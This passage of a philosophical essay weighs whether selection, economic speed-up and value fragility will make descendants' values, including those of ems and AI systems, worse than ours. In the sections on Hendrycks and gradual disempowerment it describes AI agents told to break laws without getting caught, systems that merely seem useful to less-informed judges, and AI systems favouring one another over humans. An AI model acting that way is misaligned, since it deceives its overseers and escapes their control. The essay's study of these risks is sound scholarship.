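Power also did much to spread opposition to slavery. From 1808 the Royal Navy hunted slave ships off West Africa, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize them. Brazil then suppressed its slave trade, although its landowners had not been persuaded that slavery was wrong. So people can adopt a value for reasons and then spread it through military power.

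### When people can afford to be persuaded

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain when moral reasons can influence people. They focus mainly on inclusive morality, which gives full moral standing to strangers, foreigners and, to some degree, animals. In their view, people evolved to limit moral concern to their own group when outsiders seem to bring disease, raids or competition for food, but to be able to extend it when life is safe. Argument can then persuade them to do so.

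Buchanan and Powell think people need institutions and habits of reasoning that let them notice when they are treating someone unfairly, as well as safety. They also think selection alone is a poor explanation of inclusive morality. It can explain why people help relatives, neighbours and trading partners, but a Londoner who gave up sugar in 1791 because of slaves he would never meet got nothing back from them.

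Hanson, Buchanan and Powell all say that people become more egalitarian when they are rich and safe, but they disagree about what wealth does. Hanson thinks it releases attitudes that people had all along, while Buchanan and Powell think it removes an obstacle, as turning off a loud radio lets people hear what someone is saying. Survey data on wealth and values can't easily distinguish these explanations, since both predict the same correlation. It would help to know whether newly rich people extend their concern only in ways foragers would have approved of. Concern for laboratory mice and people on other continents doesn't look much like a return to the attitudes of small forager bands.

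Buchanan and Powell's account also implies that inclusive morality can be reversed. A politician can narrow people's moral concern by making them feel threatened, for example by persuading them that a minority carries disease, even if nobody has refuted the case for equal treatment. By the same reasoning, descendants who lived in poverty and constant competition might lose inclusive values without finding anything wrong with those values.

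A commentary in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (July 2026) separates progress from selection even further by treating moral progress as a departure from the equilibria that selection produces. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. For example, if every family in a valley avenges insults, a family that stops doing so looks weak and loses its cattle, so revenge persists even if everyone is sick of it.

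If progress consists in leaving such equilibria, past improvement and future selection work in opposite directions, and the asymmetry looks strong. But people who have left an equilibrium also have to avoid being drawn back. The families in the valley can do this by setting up a court that punishes cattle thieves, so that a family no longer loses by giving up revenge. Forgiveness then becomes the safer policy, and selection favours it.

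### Progress that nobody planned

That possibility supports the view that selection and improvement are compatible. The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that societies contain mechanisms that tend to push them towards moral improvement. He thinks this requires no mysterious purpose in history, because cultural evolution can build up better norms and institutions over time.

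People accept that a useful technique can spread without being understood. In parts of the Amazon, women scrape, wash and boil bitter manioc over several days, which removes the cyanide. Few of them could have explained the chemistry, but families who followed the custom stayed healthier, and others copied them. A custom of taking quarrels to court could spread in the same way. Villages that had it would lose fewer young men to feuds and attract more trade, so their neighbours would imitate them. Murders would fall without anyone having to prove that revenge is wrong.

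If Sauer is right, people can't dismiss a future value simply because selection favoured it. But selection improves things only where what helps a custom spread also helps the people who live under it. Courts meet this condition much better than slavery does. Slavery may have helped farming empires build roads and win wars, but it harmed the slaves. Morris's history contains both kinds of custom, so it doesn't justify trusting or distrusting selection in general. To judge a particular value, we would need to know who gains when it spreads and whether those who lose can refuse it or leave.

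### Hanson's change of emphasis

In his writing from 2024 to 2026, Hanson became much more worried about recent changes in values. He thinks cultures used to stay adaptive because there were many of them, they competed hard, and their values and surroundings changed slowly. Now a few large cultures dominate the world, most people are safe and rich, and values change quickly. For a time societies could still improve by copying more successful ones, but they have copied each other so much that little variety is left. He calls the result cultural drift.

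In *Staying Like Foragers* he tries to test the direction of these changes. He asked three large language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to label each as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes the models could classify, 37% were towards forager ways in the period from 1400 to 1726, 59% and 65% in the next two centuries, and 89% in the century up to 2026.

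The rise fits his theory, since people in the West were much richer in the last period than in the first. But the models both chose the changes and labelled them, and because all three were trained on much the same writing, their answers are not independent. They may also have picked the reforms that modern historians like to write about, most of which reduced somebody's rank.

If the numbers are roughly right, 89% of the changes over the last century went the same way, so it is misleading to call them "drift", which suggests random movement. Hanson uses the word for any change that selection doesn't steer, including this return to older attitudes. He thinks the young people who went to school together and formed their own cultures have driven rapid change with little regard for whether it is adaptive. He expects our civilisation to fall, and the descendants of groups like the Amish and the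 Haredim, who have many children and keep apart from the main culture, to replace it.

Hanson had partly raised this worry in an earlier post, *Forage vs Farm Future*. There he expected growing wealth to bring less war and less cruelty to people and animals, and thought the change would make people feel happier and more natural. But he doubted that forager ways would be adaptive in a competitive future, and he now gives that risk more weight.

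Suppose a farmer in 1700 had said that people who stopped fearing God and marrying young would end up with too few children to carry on. Hanson now judges moral change by how adaptive it is, and by that standard the farmer had a point. His values had also survived many generations of hard competition, which ours have not. Someone who judges by adaptiveness should give our ancestors' condemnation more weight than it gets in the ancestor-condemnation argument, at least on customs that affect survival.

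Not all of the farmer's complaints become more convincing, though. His customs were tested over centuries, but only in farming societies, so they are no guide to whether women should work in laboratories and may be a poor guide to how a rich city can raise its birth rate.

The same standard could still support the argument's conclusion. If our values are maladaptive, our disapproval of well-adapted descendants deserves even less weight than the farmer's disapproval of us. But this is a different argument, because it depends on our being worse judges than our ancestors were and so gives up the symmetry claim.

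Few people outside this debate would accept adaptiveness as the standard of right and wrong. Korsgaard's distinction applies here too. Commenting on Morris in a review, Pitetti complains of an "apologia for power", and anyone who equates good values with successful ones invites the same complaint. Forced labour spread through nearly every farming society, so judged by adaptiveness, foragers who despised the farmers' kings and slave-owners had outdated values, though we would say they were right.

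Hanson has a better case if he treats survival as necessary for a culture's other aims, not as the whole aim. A culture that disappears can't protect anything it cares about, and its successors may throw away most of it. Even someone who thinks adaptiveness has nothing to do with goodness can accept that as a reason to worry about falling birth rates, though it doesn't show that whatever survives is worth having.

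### Debunking the future and the past

People who fear future selection often rely on a debunking argument, one that discredits a belief by explaining where it came from. If ems approve of ending copies because firms stopped copying the ems who objected, their approval seems to be no evidence about whether ending a copy is wrong, since they would approve either way.

But selection also shaped the feelings we use to judge them. Parents who cared intensely about their own children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and fear of death kept people alive long enough to have children. If being a product of selection discredits the em's calm about ending, it seems to discredit our horror too. The philosopher Sharon Street made a similar argument against moral realism in 2006. She argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce also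 matched moral truths that had nothing to do with reproduction.

Michael Dale and Bradford Saad, in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024), apply evolutionary debunking arguments to giving AI systems the right values. If the evolutionary origins of some human values discredit them, it isn't clear that anyone should want an AI to share them. The same doubt applies to holding our descendants to human values. Anyone who objects to our descendants' values because selection produced them has to explain why he trusts his own, which selection also shaped.

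He could accept the argument in both cases, but then he loses his grounds for condemning the ems or for thinking that abolition was an improvement. A more promising reply is that being produced by selection doesn't by itself discredit anything. Selection gave us eyesight, and we trust our eyes because creatures that saw cliffs where there were none, or missed real ones, did badly. A debunking argument works only if selection would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

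That test gives different results for different values. Suppose morality is partly about how people can live together on terms they can all accept. Selection among small groups whose members could leave would then have favoured some true beliefs, such as that cheating one's partners is wrong, because groups that lacked this belief broke up. The belief that foreigners matter less would have spread whether or not it was true, because groups that held it could rob their neighbours without guilt. Selection by a firm that copies its most productive workers looks more like the second case, because the firm gains from a worker who doesn't mind ending, whether or not ending harms him.

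So we can distrust a future value because of how selection produced it without distrusting everything that humans have inherited. But the same reasoning also gives us reason to distrust some inherited values, including a preference for one's own kind that probably contributes to the fear of strange descendants. Debunking is less of a problem for anti-realists, because they don't think their values were supposed to match independent truths. They can keep caring about their children after learning why they do, but an em can also keep caring about its work after learning why it does.

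### What each history does to the comparison

Suppose selection produced a past change that was good, as a decline of private revenge may have been. Then the ancestors who condemned it were wrong, and future changes don't differ from it merely because selection produces them. The symmetry claim holds if future selection will also favour customs that are good for the people who live under them. If it will favour whatever suits an employer, the two cases have little in common except that both are called selection.

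Selection favoured farmers' respect for kings, which only seemed good to the people it had shaped. If most of our own values are like that, we closely resemble our descendants, and the symmetry claim is at its strongest. But the rest of the argument then loses its support. The ancestors who condemned us may have been right, so their record gives us no reason to ignore our own condemnation of our descendants' values.

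When reasons led to a good change in values, the people who condemned it were missing something they could have learned, as Newton did. The symmetry claim could then hold for a descendant who changed his mind after hearing both sides, but fail for a neighbour who held the same opinion because nobody had copied the people who disagreed.

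## What selection would do to future values

Selection makes the world better or worse depending on whether the values that spread tend to be good. In 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an exact equation for this relation.

Let w stand for the number of successors that somebody with a certain set of values leaves, whether these are children, pupils or copies. Biologists call this number fitness. Let v stand for how much the values are worth by some fixed standard. If successors inherit the values faithfully, average worth changes in one generation by

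Δv̄ = Cov(w, v) / w̄

A bar over a letter means an average. The covariance, Cov(w, v), is the average of w × v minus w̄ × v̄. It is positive if people with better values tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Each group's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by w / w̄, so the new average worth is the average of w × v divided by w̄. Subtracting the old average, v̄, gives the formula.

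Suppose that half of a population are players, who keep time for friends and music, and half are strivers, who don't. Players have fitness w = 1.0 and values of worth v = 10, while strivers have w = 1.2 and v = 4. Average fitness is 1.1 and average worth is 7. The average of w × v is 7.4, and 1.1 × 7 is 7.7, so the covariance is −0.3. Dividing by average fitness gives about −0.27, so average worth falls from 7 to about 6.73 in one generation. If strivers instead start at 1% of the population, they reach 99% after about 50 generations, and average worth falls from 9.94 to 4.06.

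This calculation doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Strivers who leave 1.2 successors each spread at the same rate whether they are proud or ashamed of their values. But the change in average worth does depend on who scores the values. If strivers give their own values 10 and the players' values 4, average worth rises from 7 to about 7.27. The same change over a generation is a decline by one standard and progress by the other, so anyone who says that selection will make values worse has to say which standard makes the covariance negative.

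The short equation also assumes that successors inherit values unchanged. Price's full version adds a term for the ways successors differ from the people they succeed, as when a daughter gives up her parents' religion. In the example, average worth would stay at 7 if one in twelve of the strivers' successors became players. Human children often depart from their parents' values, so persuasion can counteract selection. An exact copy of an em starts out with all the original's values, so selection among ems would meet less resistance.

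### Work without play

The philosopher Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways the covariance could be negative. In one, uploads (his word for ems) can divide their minds into parts and rent parts from others. An upload who dislikes arithmetic pays a specialist module to do her accounts. Later she rents a module for language, and then one that makes her decisions. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually, other structures may replace whole human-like minds. If none of these structures is conscious, the society will be rich and technically brilliant, but no one will be there to benefit.

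In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work, aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People joke, dance, play games and fall in love because the tendency to do so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. He sees no reason to be confident that this tendency will keep helping.

One hope is that future minds might keep play if it works as a signal that is hard to fake. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to support it, and a witty person may be showing off a good brain. Bostrom has three doubts about this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. Future minds may also find more efficient ways to prove their qualities, just as a bank judges a borrower by his financial statements rather than his watch. Finally, some displays have little value in themselves.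 The Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

Bostrom uses both scenarios to challenge the assumption that evolution will continue in a good direction because it has done so until now. He doesn't predict either one. He adds that past success would be weak evidence even that life usually does well. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, we would still find ourselves on one of the others. This argument works for the rise of intelligent life, but not for more recent changes in values. People could have asked these questions in a world that had never abolished slavery, so our being here to ask them doesn't explain why slavery was abolished.

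Alexander's *Book Review* raises a similar fear with the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants to drive her child to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, and each replacement raises profits. Then machine-run companies replace the customers and shareholders too. This economy could keep growing and even colonise other planets, although nobody would benefit from it. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land, and he thinks the em world is an early stage of it.

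Ems end up this way because employers can adjust their minds. Hanson himself suggests that ems might suppress their sexual desires. Alexander also expects simulated stimulants, with a larger dose for any em who starts thinking about philosophy at work. An employer might also control the part of the em's brain that produces pleasure. Even if 99% of people found this horrifying, firms could copy the 1% who didn't mind.

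### Breaks, daydreams and love

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. Workers whose minds wander may notice a hidden problem or an opportunity. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships, and workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who are better at office politics. These habits developed because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson thinks it makes more sense to repair and adapt them than to throw them all out. He offers Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, as an example of the sort of person who would be worth copying in an em economy with their mind much as it is.

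That is a good answer to the claim that competition would almost immediately strip ems of everything but work. Some of the things people value also help them compete. But competition preserves a habit only to the extent that the habit is useful. In a passage Alexander quotes from Hanson's book, Hanson writes that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute and rest restores it by 1% per minute, so about a tenth of the working day has to be break time. An em could expect to get that tenth, but not a free afternoon merely because it would enjoy one.

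Holidays could shrink even further. *Book Review* describes an arrangement in which one em goes on holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, which work for twenty-four hours and then end. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully, but at any moment about 99.9% of the ems are working. The employer gets any productivity benefit from holidays while paying for very few of them.

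Employers would also keep looking for substitutes. A commenter on Hanson's reply observed that a company would have every reason to switch to an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power. If somebody found a way to spot hidden problems that used less computing power than daydreaming, daydreaming could disappear even though it is useful.

Hanson admits he is not offering "long term assurances". In a later post, *On Evolved Values*, he expects our descendants to care mainly about reproduction. He can see no way to avoid this except to stop or greatly slow evolution, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation and might cause that civilisation to slowly decay. His defence of breaks and daydreams therefore applies to the early em era at most. Even if friendship survived, an em might keep friends only because they improved its chances of being copied, and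 many people would consider it a loss if nobody cared about friends for their own sake.

### Patience and honesty

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has the same reasons to survive, acquire resources and defend them, whatever they ultimately want to do with them. Suppose one man wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist will expand as fast as his rival and help people later, because otherwise his rival would take over everything. If everybody behaves like this, fitness doesn't depend on people's ultimate aims, so the covariance between fitness and the worth of those aims is zero. Christiano therefore thinks it is a mistake to picture the future as falling into ruthless competition.

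On this view, selection favours patience. Investors who can wait end up richer, and people who care about government a hundred years from now use their influence to shape it rather than to win today's disputes. Most selfish wishes concern what happens to oneself fairly soon, so Christiano expects them to lose influence over time. The remaining wishes would mostly concern what society should be like in the long run. He thinks these are much closer to people's stated moral views, so the covariance would be positive.

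Christiano gives two reasons why history hasn't looked like this. Animals, including humans, rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution has favoured more direct drives. Parents also can't pass on their values reliably, so each generation partly starts again. Minds that planned well and could choose their successors' values would have neither limitation. Exact copying, which helps the strivers in the example above, would also help patient altruists.

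Patience can mean leaving people without help for a long time, though. Suppose two funds earn 5% a year, and one gives away 1% of its wealth each year to people who need help now, so it grows at 4%. After a century the fund that gives nothing is 2.6 times as large as the other, and after a thousand years about 14,000 times as large. Altruists can therefore compete as well as anyone only if they give away almost nothing until the competition is over. It might end once every resource had an owner who could defend it. Before then, the workers in an economy that altruists controlled might live much like the workers in Bostrom's second scenario.

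Selection for patience also favors good and terrible aims equally. Someone who wants unbelievers to suffer forever can save and expand as carefully as someone who wants people to be happy. Christiano's optimism depends on his estimate of what people want in the long term. He guesses that a mixture of everyone's long-term aims would be worse than his own, perhaps by a factor of 10, but probably not 1,000. He also thinks altruists could produce most of the value in the world with only 1% of its resources. He grants that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of his argument, concludes that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good future, because too many factors interact and many are still unknown.

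Selection can sometimes find a rare good thing among many useless ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that flight evolved more than once, even though only a tiny fraction of possible genomes would produce a working wing, and suggests that people might likewise reach a very good future even if few possible futures are very good. But wings evolved because flying helped animals survive. People can aim at a good future even if doing so gives them no advantage, whereas selection will favour good values only if they give their holders an advantage.

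Good values are often an advantage when people need each other. A shopkeeper who cheats her customers loses them, and they warn their friends. Vampire bats feed members of their group who have found no blood that night. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most others.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) doubts that the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would make AI systems kind to humans. Returning favours makes sense only while both sides have something to offer, which is why people rarely cooperate with ravens. Helping relatives would lead AI systems to favour one another. Competition between groups makes chimpanzees loyal to their own troop but vicious towards others, and a group of only AI systems would do better than a mixed one once the humans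 had nothing to contribute.

These arguments mostly concern how AI systems would treat us, and leave open whether the systems might be honest and even generous with one another. If Hanson is right that AI systems are our descendants, a society of such systems might have good values by a standard that gives humans no special place, but it would do badly by any standard that takes into account what happened to the humans. Hendrycks doubts that generosity would last even among AI systems, because selfish ones could exploit generous ones and spread faster.

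### How strong selection would be

Hendrycks's paper was an early attempt to show that natural selection would shape AI as well as living things. It relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, since there will be many designs, developers build new systems on old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. But car models and songs meet the conditions too, so meeting them doesn't tell us how strong selection will be. That depends on the size of the advantage:

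| Advantage per generation | Generations to go from 1% to 99% | Time at 25 years per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 190 | about 4,700 years |
| 20% | about 50 | about 1,300 years |
| 100% | about 13 | about 330 years |

Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to make the advantages large. In one case he imagines, most firms tell their AI agents not to break the law, while a less responsible firm tells its agents not to get caught. The unscrupulous agents do better over time because they have more options, even though they rarely need the extra ones. Other firms must then copy the instruction or lose business. Hendrycks calls agents that spread this way "selfish", meaning only that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

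One of his other examples is more cheerful. People stopped using Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and competition gave them better browsers. When TikTok succeeded with short, addictive videos, though, its rivals copied those too. Users could easily tell that a browser was slow, but they found it harder to resist videos they might later wish they hadn't watched. Selection by customers works well if they can judge what they are getting and can leave. Hendrycks points out that an AI system that merely seems useful may spread as readily as one that is useful, especially if it has more information than the people judging it.

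In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary people's choices have counted for so much because companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and beliefs need people to hold them. Harmful customs have often spread, but one that badly weakened a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. If AI systems take over most human work, this protection against harmful customs will weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and an ideology that AI systems pass on to one another can survive without human believers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, calls this one of the paper's best points and says that cultural evolution has so far kept people economically productive, and therefore alive.

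But keeping people alive and productive is a low standard. Farming societies kept slaves for thousands of years without collapsing. Institutions' dependence on people has probably ruled out the very worst values, but it hasn't made selection reliably favour good ones. Kulveit and colleagues describe the protection as far from perfect.

People and AI systems working together might also spread values that the people don't share. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, considers human-AI teams whose work fits human values less well than work that people do alone. If these teams are more efficient, they could still outcompete people working alone, and a growing share of important work would then go against human values. The study presents this as a possibility that its findings make worth considering, not as something already happening across the economy.

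Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, so in their account society slides towards disaster with no serious opposition. People also respond to what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, people who expect to lose control to AI might organise against it long before that happens, and change the outcome.

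The reply makes the disaster look less inevitable, because Price's equation doesn't rule out people changing their minds or their laws. Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, but they think the companies replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance is also much harder if rivals profit from it. For example, a country that banned the most ruthless AI agents might please its citizens but fall behind its neighbours.

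Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. This is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which might be a democratic world government or a stable alliance. It could tax minds that rent out their functions and subsidise minds that play, so that playing no longer put anyone at a disadvantage. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives three conditions, any one of which could in principle stop competition from producing an outcome almost nobody wants: a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. With such a defensive advantage, a playful society could keep what it had against more efficient neighbours. Bostrom would still regret the loss of resources it didn't own, such as uninhabited planets, which the efficient neighbours would probably reach first.

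### Large families

Birth rates can change a population's values even without ems or AI. Bostrom observes that most people don't try to have as many descendants as they can. If they did, men would queue to donate to sperm banks, and couples in rich countries would not so often have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed as they are, he would expect people to evolve a stronger wish for children or a dislike of birth control. Culture might change faster, through the spread of beliefs that favour large families and reject contraception.

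Some religious communities already hold such beliefs, and Hanson forecasts that groups like the Amish and the Haredim will replace the present civilisation if they keep growing. Suppose that one such community makes up 1% of a country and averages six children per couple, while everybody else averages 1.6. If nobody leaves, the community becomes more than half of the population in the fourth generation, after about a century. But if half of its children leave as adults and have as few children as their new neighbours, its share never rises above about 32%. These figures are invented, but they show why a forecast based on birth rates alone can be badly wrong.

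If children did stay in the communities, the typical values of the future would be closer to those of our ancestors. More people would marry young, worship regularly and expect obedience from their children. Unlike the future Bostrom fears, this one would preserve much of human play, since people in these communities sing, hold feasts and keep a day of rest. The more likely losses are women's careers and some of everyone's freedom to doubt. Selection by birth rate would matter much less if uploads arrived, since Bostrom thinks an upload population could double within days.

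If our descendants returned to old values, the ancestor-condemnation argument would have a strange implication. Someone who thinks his great-grandfather was wrong to demand obedience from his wife would think the same of a great-grandson who demanded it, yet according to the argument, he should trust only his judgement of the great-grandfather. His objection to the great-grandson's values couldn't be put down to unfamiliarity alone, since people lived by them for centuries and left plenty of testimony about what it was like.

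### Which ancestors we resemble

The covariance in Price's equation equals the correlation between fitness and worth, multiplied by their standard deviations. Selection could therefore do more harm in the future than it did in the past if some values spread much faster than others, or if fitness were less correlated with worth.

Stronger selection does harm only if the values that spread are worse. If honest traders do better than cheats, for example, fiercer competition spreads honesty sooner. When the values that spread are worse, stronger selection is also harder to offset. When the strivers had an advantage of 20%, one in twelve of their successors had to become players to keep average worth at 7. With an advantage of 100%, one in four would have to.

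A lower correlation between success and worth could do harm even if selection were no stronger than before. The main reason to expect a lower correlation is Kulveit and colleagues' argument that customs and institutions will no longer need people. Their argument is about incentives, and nobody has measured the correlation in any period, so we can't say with much confidence how far it would fall.

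Selection is not new. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* cites the rise of agriculture as a change that competition forced on people without anyone choosing it. Whether selection sets our descendants apart from us therefore depends on which past change we compare theirs with. Arguments helped turn Britons against slavery. If employers shaped ems' values by choosing whom to copy, the ems would have reached those values by a worse route than the Britons did, and we would have reason to start with a higher estimate of the chance that the change is bad. But compared with the farmers who came to revere kings, the ems would be a new case only if selection were stronger this time or the values it favoured were less likely to be good.

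## Whether greater speed and distance break the comparison

Even if selection is no worse for our descendants than it was for the farmers who came to revere kings, our descendants' values may differ from ours much more than ours differ from our ancestors'. Everyone in recorded history had a human body, a human brain and a childhood among other people. AI successors may have none of these, and they may change far faster than people ever have.

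Hanson also expects values to change quickly and far, but he doesn't think AI is the main reason. In 2023 he argued from three assumptions: human cultures are very plastic; over the last 100,000 years they have changed greatly, at rates that roughly followed the growth of technology and the economy; and that growth will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. If these are right, even our biological descendants will soon have values very different from ours. They would be "unaligned", the term AI researchers use for a system whose goals differ from its makers'. Some of them might arrive while we are still alive, and have more power than we do.

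Nobody can check the second assumption directly, since the foragers of 50,000 years ago left tools and beads but no record of what they thought wrong. The third extrapolates from two earlier jumps in economic growth. As Lantz paraphrases Hanson, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the forager era, about every 1,000 years until a few centuries ago, and every 15 years or so now. Growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects another transition in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months. At fifty times today's pace, it would double every 3.6 months. Two jumps are not many to extrapolate from, but they show that jumps of this size can happen.

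### Five thousand years in a century

At fifty times the present rate, a century contains 5,000 years of change. If values drift at random, their distance from ours grows only with the square root of time, so they end up about 7 times as far away as after an ordinary century. If they keep moving in one direction, they end up 50 times as far away. With the mixture of drift and steady shift used earlier to model the past, they end up about 17 times as far away. The table gives distances as multiples of how far values move in an ordinary century.

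| Time at fifty times today's pace | Years of change at today's pace | Doublings of the economy | Distance if change is random | Distance if it keeps one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decade | 500 | 33 | 2.2 | 5 |
| A century | 5,000 | 333 | 7.1 | 50 |

The economy could hardly grow this fast for a century. After 333 doublings, it would be about 10¹⁰⁰ times its present size, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But even a decade of such growth would include more doublings than the past 100,000 years. By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled about ten times in 10,000 years of farming and less than once in the 90,000 years before that. Even at today's pace, it could have doubled only 18 times since 1750. That makes fewer than 30 doublings, compared with 33 in the decade. If values really follow the economy, they would change more in those ten years than in all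 of that history, and none of our ancestors went through anything similar.

Human values might not change that fast, though. People pick up many of their values while they are young, and at this pace the economy would double about 67 times during a twenty-year childhood. Digital minds wouldn't have to wait for a childhood, and in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* Hanson expects them to change much faster in every way. So his assumptions give more support for rapid change in AI systems and ems than in our biological great-grandchildren, which makes it harder to treat the two alike.

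### What a record of small changes can show

Suppose that in the ten-dimensional drift model, values within a distance of 10 from ours are good by our standards and values further away are bad. If the random changes follow a bell curve, values will almost certainly still be good after one century. The chance that they are good is about 97% after five centuries and about 0.4% after fifty. A historian who had seen five centuries of harmless change could not know where the boundary was, so he could conclude very little from them about the next forty-five.

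The boundary is invented, but Hanson reports that people who worry about AI often reason this way. They think they value only a small part of the space of possible values, so a long enough random walk will leave that part. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he didn't know what distribution a random point in that space would come from, and that the values that matter are those of the AI systems people are likely to build. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the walk as a forecast, but it doesn't help the ancestor-condemnation argument, which needs some reason to think that what held for small changes will hold for enormous ones.

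Aaronson worried more about speed than about distance. He thought people could accept a change of 1% in each generation, even if it eventually led to a very different world. If each generation keeps 99% of what it inherits, 96% remains after a century, or four generations, and 13% remains after 5,000 years, or 200 generations. If those 200 generations of change happened in a single century, 13% would still remain, but people would have much less time to influence the changes, notice a mistake, or hear from anyone who had lived under both the old values and the new.

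Hanson suspects that people who complain about speed are really objecting to something else. In *OK If Kids Grow Up Fast?* he looks back on 13 conversations with people worried about AI, most of whom accepted that biological descendants would win conflicts with them and change their values. Many said they objected to AI descendants because social change would be too fast. But in his poll on X, only about 14% said they would mind a technology that turned children into adults in two years instead of twenty, making social change ten times faster. He concludes that people simply think biological humans are special.

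A one-line poll is weak evidence for that conclusion, because respondents may not have thought about living through such a change. One reader answered that many parents already feel their children grow up too fast. Another pointed out that Hanson himself believes human culture has changed too quickly for competition between groups to keep up. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because anyone who blames fast change for today's maladaptive customs has a reason to fear even faster change. Hanson does ask whether digital minds would have the same problem, since their cultures might also have too little variety and competition.

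Speed also affects who does the adapting. Hanson told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that he didn't think change would outpace our ability to adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said whoever were the dominant actors in the economy. By that standard, a world of ems could be adapting very well even if every human was unable to keep up.

### Bodies, brains and childhoods

Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a civilisation spread across the galaxy that had the values of China in 2000 BC, but he wouldn't say the same of whatever AI systems came to want. He attributed the difference to the way biological humans work. The AI researcher Katja Grace similarly suggested that although human values have changed, a core of them, such as caring about happiness, has changed little.

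Hanson replied to Grace that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and he attributes most of our values to culture rather than DNA. In *OK If Kids Grow Up Fast?* he adds that people who want a fixed core should object less to AI systems whose core is harder to change. That would be reassuring if developers knew how to put the right values in that core.

His evidence for plasticity is a list of how values have changed, so it leaves out whatever has never changed. Anthropologists have found societies that disagree about marriage, gods and revenge, but none whose members were indifferent to pain or felt nothing for any of their children. All the variation so far has come from one kind of brain, so it can't show how far values would vary if the brain varied too. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises the physicist Max Tegmark's view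 that a machine is changeable at every level, from what it has learned to its hardware.

Hanson has a good answer to part of this. He thinks it is unfair to compare AI systems of the distant future with today's humans, because early AI systems will be a lot like us and later humans may not be. Systems trained on human writing do start out with much of our culture. But that doesn't guarantee that the hundredth generation will still be like us, and an AI lineage would have fewer fixed traits to slow its change.

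### If value is fragile

Yudkowsky argues that even a short distance could be disastrous because value is fragile. If a powerful mind pursues values slightly different from ours, he thinks, almost nothing of worth will remain. He imagines a future that keeps everything we care about except our dislike of boredom, where people repeat one perfect experience forever. If the future lacked only our wish for contact with reality, people would live in machines that gave them pleasant illusions. If it lacked only consciousness, there would be achievements but nobody to enjoy them.

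The argument that value is fragile depends on how strongly a mind pursues its goals. The same actions can serve two goals in ordinary life but not at the extremes. Suppose a planner divides 100 units of effort between joy and variety, and the worth of the result is the two multiplied together. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, and a 60–40 split in favor of joy still gives 2,400. But a planner who cares only about joy, and has the power to get exactly that, puts in all 100 units and gets 100 × 0 = 0. If worth is the sum instead, every split gives 100. So whether value is fragile depends on whether more of one good thing can make up for the loss of another.

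Whether greater speed and distance break the comparison also depends on what kind of mistake is likely. Grace points out that you could call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks how many humans would fail Yudkowsky's test. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience forever, or with living in an experience machine. If they would still think so after reflection, they threaten what Yudkowsky considers valuable just as a strange AI would. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative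 utilitarians might empty it of life.

Carlsmith extends this to your own future self. Your values might shift slightly if you read a book, fall in love or have indigestion. If every small difference is fatal, you can't trust yourself next week either, and only your present self is fit to rule the universe. He thinks some of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead to this conclusion without qualification, though he doesn't accept it or attribute it to Yudkowsky.

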